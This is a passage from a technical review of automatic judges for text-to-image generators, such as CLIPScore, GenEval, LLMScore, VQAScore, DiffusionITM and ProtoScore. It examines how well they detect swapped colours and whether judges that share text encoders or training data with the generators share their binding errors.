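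A misreading that FlanT5 shares with T5 might do less harm than one that CLIPScore shares with Stable Diffusion, because FlanT5 processes the prompt together with the image. *A Comprehensive Study of Decoder-Only LLMs for Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) offers a partial check, since it compares generators that use CLIP, T5 and various language models as text encoders, and computes VQAScore with both CLIP-FlanT5 and GPT-4o. The two versions of VQAScore showed correlated trends, but CLIP-FlanT5 separated the generators less clearly than GPT-4o did. A large bias toward generators that use T5 would probably have weakened this correlation, but a small one could have gone unnoticed.

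### GenEval

*GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) checks the objects before the colours. Mask2Former, a detector trained on MS-COCO photographs, first finds the cup and the bowl and traces their outlines. GenEval then crops the image to the cup and paints everything outside its outline grey. CLIP ViT-L/14 compares the result with phrases such as "a photo of a red cup" and "a photo of a blue cup", one for each possible colour, and "blue" should score highest. GenEval repeats these steps for the bowl, then marks the image as incorrect and reports which colours were wrong.

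Stable Diffusion 1 uses the text encoder from the same CLIP version, but GenEval gives CLIP only one object at a time, so CLIP doesn't need to match colours to objects. Ghosh and colleagues used Cohen's kappa to measure how much this helps. Kappa is 0 when two sets of judgments agree no more than expected by chance and 1 when they agree completely. On prompts with two coloured objects, GenEval's agreement with people was 0.01 without cropping or masking, 0.33 with cropping, 0.47 with masking and 0.49 with both. Agreement between the human annotators was 0.65.

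CLIP's text encoder could still cause mistakes with objects with a typical colour. If it represents "a blue banana" poorly, GenEval might classify a blue banana as yellow. It would then reject a correct image, which is a different problem from missing a binding error.

CLIPScore's kappa on the same prompts was 0.47, almost as high as GenEval's. The comparison favoured CLIPScore, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict the evidence that it is bad at binding. Ghosh and colleagues chose the CLIP version that agreed best with their annotators, OpenCLIP ViT-H/14, and then the best cutoff for each task. In addition, a third of the images were retrieved by CLIP from a web collection rather than generated. Scenes with two unusual coloured objects are rare in that collection, and none of the retrieved images for these prompts passed GenEval. A judge can reject many such images because an object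 is missing, without detecting any swapped colours.

The study also includes part of a crossed comparison, because Stable Diffusion 2.1 uses the OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 text encoder and DeepFloyd uses T5. Their average CLIPScores were nearly equal, at 36.2 for Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 36.5 for DeepFloyd, although their human scores were 0.57 and 0.72. If these averages came from the ViT-H/14 judge, a same-encoder advantage could have narrowed the gap. But Stable Diffusion XL scored 36.7 without that encoder, so a generator can match DeepFloyd without the advantage.

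Because GenEval reports each object's colour, evaluators can use it to find images with swapped colours for people to confirm. Ghosh and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion 2.1 swapped colours much more often than DeepFloyd, so an evaluator would have to generate more images with DeepFloyd to collect the same number of errors. The detector or the colour classifier sometimes makes mistakes on objects with holes, overlapping objects of the same type and simple drawings, so an unusual image style could also affect which errors GenEval finds.

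### Language models as graders

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *LLMScore*, asked GPT-4 to grade images from written descriptions. A model called BLIP-2 captions the whole image, and another, GRiT, describes its regions. GPT-4 combines these into a description of each object and compares it with the prompt. In one version, the score is

½ × (matching objects / requested objects) + ½ × (matching attributes / requested attributes)

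The faulty image has both requested objects but neither colour on the right object, so it should score ½ × 2/2 + ½ × 0/2 = 0.5. If GPT-4 counted red and blue as matches just because both colours appear, the score would be 1. GPT-4 also can't detect an error that the descriptions leave out.

Lu and colleagues compared the judges with human ratings on Attribute Binding Contrast, a set of prompts designed to test binding. The table gives Kendall's τ, which is 1 if the judge and the people rank the images in the same order and 0 if the rankings are unrelated. BLIP-ITM processes an image and a text together, then scores how well they match.

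| Judge | Images from Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Images from DALL-E 2 |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| negCLIP | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| BLIP-ITM | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| LLMScore | 0.40 | 0.40 |

CLIP's scores had almost no relation to the human ratings. But both generators rely on CLIP, so the table can't show whether CLIP would have done better on images from a T5 generator. LLMScore did best here, although it had ranked one pair of generators in the wrong order on binding in Rambhatla and Misra's comparison.

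More recent judges process the image directly. Lin and colleagues tested two methods that asked GPT-4-Vision for a grade. Their group scores on Winoground were 36.3% and 34.5%, compared with 46.0% for VQAScore with CLIP-FlanT5 and 85.5% for people. These models date from early 2024, and the best multimodal ones have improved considerably since then.

### Vision-language models in both generator and judge

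Some newer generators use a vision-language model, which processes both images and text, as their text encoder. According to public descriptions, Alibaba's Qwen-Image, released in 2025, uses Qwen2.5-VL, and Black Forest Labs' FLUX.2 uses a model from Mistral. Evaluators also use vision-language models as judges. In *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics*, Roy, Bhatia and Eger (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B to build a judge called ProtoScore.

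If someone used ProtoScore to grade Qwen-Image, the generator and the judge would share a language model, Qwen2.5-VL, much as Stable Diffusion 1 and a ViT-L/14 judge share a text encoder. The consequences could differ because Qwen2.5-VL learned to answer detailed questions about images, whereas CLIP only had to match images with captions. That training should have made Qwen2.5-VL better at keeping track of which object is red. But if it misunderstands a prompt, the generator could produce the wrong image and the judge could approve it.

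None of the studies discussed here tests a Qwen-based judge on images from Qwen-Image, so none measures favouritism or shared misses for this pair. Roy and colleagues generated their images with a version of FLUX.1. The closest evidence comes from Koyama and colleagues, who found that multimodal models favoured their own image captions and sometimes those of related models. This may not carry over to images, because a judge can recognize familiar wording in a caption more directly than a text encoder's influence on an image.

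### Which overlaps could matter for binding

The next table lists the main components of each judge. The entries for BLIP, BLIP-2 and Qwen2.5-VL are based on general descriptions of those models. *ReNO* (2024) identifies the image network in GenEval's detector as a Swin Transformer, which is separate from CLIP.

| Judge | Model that processes the text | Image encoder | Notable training data | Overlap with generators |
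|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore with ViT-L/14 | CLIP | CLIP | 400 million web images with text | Text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1, XL and 3 |
| TIFA | A language model for the questions, a VQA model for the answers | Depends on the VQA model | Depends on the models | Depends on the models |
| BLIP-VQA | BLIP | BLIP's own vision transformer | Captioned images, partly from LAION | Training images of Stable Diffusion |
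| VQAScore with CLIP-FlanT5 | FlanT5 | CLIP | Public VQA datasets | Related to T5 in Imagen, DeepFloyd and Stable Diffusion 3 |
| VQAScore with LLaVA-1.5 | Llama-2 | CLIP | Public VQA datasets | None with the text encoders of the generators above |
| GenEval | CLIP ViT-L/14, for colour phrases | Swin Transformer for objects, CLIP for colours | MS-COCO for the detector | Text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1, XL and 3 |
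| LLMScore | GPT-4 | BLIP-2 and GRiT | Visual Genome and MS-COCO for GRiT | No known shared text encoder |
| ProtoScore | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen2.5-VL | 10,000 image pairs from FLUX.1 | Text encoder of Qwen-Image |

A shared text encoder matters most when the judge uses it to determine which colour belongs to which object. CLIPScore uses its encoder this way, but GenEval uses a detector instead. GenEval is therefore much less likely to share a binding error with Stable Diffusion 1, although it contains the same CLIP model.

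CLIPScore, LLaVA-1.5 and CLIP-FlanT5 all depend on a CLIP image encoder, so agreement between them is weaker confirmation than agreement between CLIPScore and GenEval's detector. If the encoder fails to detect a small red cup, all three may misjudge the image. The image encoder doesn't directly overlap with Stable Diffusion, which doesn't use one to interpret prompts.

Overlapping training data is harder to assess because two models could learn from the same mistaken captions or learn the same correct facts about colours. VQAScore with LLaVA-1.5 could be the second judge in a crossed test, since it uses neither CLIP's nor T5's text encoder, though it still uses CLIP's image encoder. GenEval's detector uses none of the three, and evaluators could replace its CLIP-based colour classifier with one that doesn't use CLIP.

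### When the generator is also the judge

A diffusion model can also judge captions by itself. Krojer, Poole-Dayan and colleagues, in *Are Diffusion Models Vision-And-Language Reasoners?*, used Stable Diffusion 2.1 in this way, with a method called DiffusionITM (for image-text matching). To choose a caption for a photograph of a red cup and a blue bowl, the method adds noise to the image and has the model predict that noise, once with each caption. For image x and caption w, the average error is

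e(x, w) = E‖ε − ε_θ(x, t, w)‖²

where ε is the noise added and ε_θ is the model's prediction at noise level t. The caption with the lower error wins. In the main experiments, Krojer and colleagues averaged over 250 combinations of noise and noise level.

Choosing between two images for one caption is harder, because some images are easier to denoise whatever the caption. The raw error then favours the same image under both captions, and Stable Diffusion's image score on Winoground was only 0.25%. DiffusionITM subtracts the error the model makes without any text:

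e(x, w) − e(x, no text)

This measures how much the caption helps, and it raised the image score to 10.2%.

Rambhatla and Misra's method, SelfEval, instead estimates the likelihood of the image step by step. For each noise sample, it computes

log p(x_T) + Σ_t log p(x_{t−1} | x_t, c)

where c is the caption, x_T is the fully noised image and each term in the sum is the log probability of one denoising step. They used 100 steps and combined the results of 10 noise samples. The table compares Winoground results for the two methods and for the raw noise error. Random guessing would score 25% in both columns.

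| Generator | Text encoder | Method | Text score | Image score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel model | CLIP | SelfEval | 17.00% | 14.00% |
| Pixel model | T5 | SelfEval | 28.25% | 12.00% |
| Latent model | CLIP | SelfEval | 22.75% | 7.25% |
| Latent model | T5 | SelfEval | 29.00% | 13.50% |
| Latent model | CLIP | Raw noise error | 34.00% | 0% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | CLIP | DiffusionITM | 37.5% | 10.2% |

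T5 has the advantage in the text score, but the pixel model with CLIP had a slightly better image score than the one with T5. For the latent model with CLIP, replacing SelfEval with the raw noise error raised the text score by 11.25 points, as much as the larger of the two gaps between CLIP and T5. These scores are therefore a poor basis for ranking text encoders unless the same method produced them.

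DiffusionITM did much better on colours in simple scenes. Krojer and colleagues tested it on pairs of captions such as "a gray cylinder and a purple sphere" and the same caption with the colours swapped. Stable Diffusion 2.1 chose correctly 84.5% of the time, compared with 53.0% for a CLIP model. This is strong evidence that CLIP's token states can preserve which colour belongs to which object, because the image network received no other information about the caption. On ordinary photographs with attributes swapped in the captions, however, Stable Diffusion scored 62.9% and the same CLIP model 62.7%, so the ability to match colours with objects in simple scenes doesn't seem to carry over.

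Krojer and colleagues also checked whether Stable Diffusion succeeded on items that CLIP and BLIP got wrong. On three sets of captions, they found no evidence that Stable Diffusion's correct answers overlapped less with CLIP's or BLIP's than those two models' answers overlapped with each other. If anything, Stable Diffusion's overlapped more. The researchers suspect that its frozen CLIP text encoder is responsible.

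This comes close to measuring shared misses, but it doesn't isolate the encoder. Any competent models will overlap on easy items, and BLIP doesn't use the CLIP text encoder that Stable Diffusion uses. A measure that corrects for chance, like the one Goel and colleagues developed for language models, would be more informative.

### Why real images can expose a fully shared error

A model that judges itself shares every component with the generator, and whether it can expose its own misunderstandings depends on where the images come from. Suppose the model systematically interprets "a red cup and a blue bowl" as a blue cup and a red bowl. If it judges an image it generated from that prompt, the image will match its interpretation and the error will stay hidden. If it judges a photograph of a red cup and a blue bowl, it will score the swapped caption higher than the correct one, and the error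 will be detectable because the correct caption is known.

The same test would expose an encoder that gave both captions identical token states. For any image, the model's noise errors would be equal for the two captions, so its choice between them would be random and its accuracy on real images would be 50%. Likelihood-based tests are therefore useful for finding a generator's weaknesses, even though the same likelihoods would give a biased comparison between its images and those of other generators.

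In *Diffusion Classifiers Understand Compositionality, but Conditions Apply*, Jeong, Uselis and colleagues (2025) tested diffusion models on their own images and on one another's. They generated images from GenEval's prompts with three versions of Stable Diffusion and kept only those that three people all judged correct. For prompts with two coloured objects, they kept 18 of the 400 images from version 1.5, 36 of the 400 from version 2.0 and 252 of the 400 from Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. The models were good at choosing the right caption for their own images but considerably worse on images from the other versions.

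Keeping only correct images made the test's answer key reliable, but it also removed the cases that would reveal an error shared by generation and judging. If a model swaps colours because it misinterprets the prompt, those images never enter the test. A model's good results on its own images therefore don't show that it would detect its own binding errors.

A low score on these tests can also reflect an unfamiliar image style as well as a poor grasp of the caption. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium averaged 39% on existing benchmarks, compared with 43% for earlier versions, although it generates complex scenes much better. Jeong and colleagues attribute this partly to the difference between its glossy images and the benchmark images. Weighting the noise levels differently, with weights tuned on 5% of the target data, recovered much of the loss. Krojer and colleagues had similarly found that Stable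 Diffusion XL scored below the older version 2.1 on almost every task.

### A shared preference for typical images

Judges can also make similar mistakes because they learned similar expectations. Roy and colleagues tested this with pairs of images for the same prompt. If the prompt asks for an animal near a pond with exactly two bamboo stalks, the correct image might show a penguin with two stalks, and the wrong one a robin with three. Both are animals, but a robin is more typical. Other prompts involved household objects, vehicles or people, and the wrong images could differ in the number, colour, size or position of something.

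Roy and colleagues tested the judges on 1,000 samples. A judge fails a sample if it scores the typical but wrong image at least as high as the correct one. A judge that guessed at random would fail half the time.

| Judge | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 71.6% |
| PickScore | 70.2% |
| VQAScore and GPT-4o | Over 45% |
| ProtoScore | 31.6% |
| GPT-5 | 24.1% |

People preferred the correct image every time in the sample they rated. CLIPScore and PickScore failed much more often than guessing would, so they were biased towards the wrong images rather than just insensitive to the errors. VQAScore's overall failure rate is close to chance, which makes it harder to interpret, but its average scores varied by subject. They were higher for the correct images of animals and objects (0.86 against 0.79 for animals) and for the wrong images of people (0.70 against 0.64).

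The generator's text encoder can't explain these preferences, because the same version of FLUX.1 made both images in each pair. CLIPScore uses CLIP's text encoder and VQAScore normally uses FlanT5, so judges can share a weakness without sharing a text encoder. There is weaker evidence that the judges share no components at all, because VQAScore normally includes a CLIP image encoder and OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4o's components. Roy and colleagues report how often each judge failed, but not whether the judges failed on the same pairs.

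Some of the labels may be unreliable. On a scale from 0 to 1, human raters gave the supposedly correct images of people an average of only 0.50 for matching the prompt, compared with 0.17 for the wrong ones. ProtoScore's result also needs caution because it was built on Qwen2.5-VL, the same model that filtered the images. The filter may have kept pairs that are easy for Qwen2.5-VL to assess. But this can't explain CLIPScore's failures or why GPT-5 did better than ProtoScore.

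In tests of binding, a judge's preference for typical images could look like a correlated blind spot. If the prompt asks for "a yellow strawberry and a red banana", a generator may produce a red strawberry and a yellow banana, whatever its text encoder. A judge that prefers typical images may approve the result, even if it shares no component with the generator. Using prompts with the usual and swapped colours equally often doesn't solve the problem, because generators will probably make more errors on the swapped ones. Most of the confirmed errors will then be typical-looking images, and a judge could miss more than half of all confirmed errors just because it prefers such images. Evaluators can reduce this effect by choosing objects with no typical colour, such as cups and bowls.
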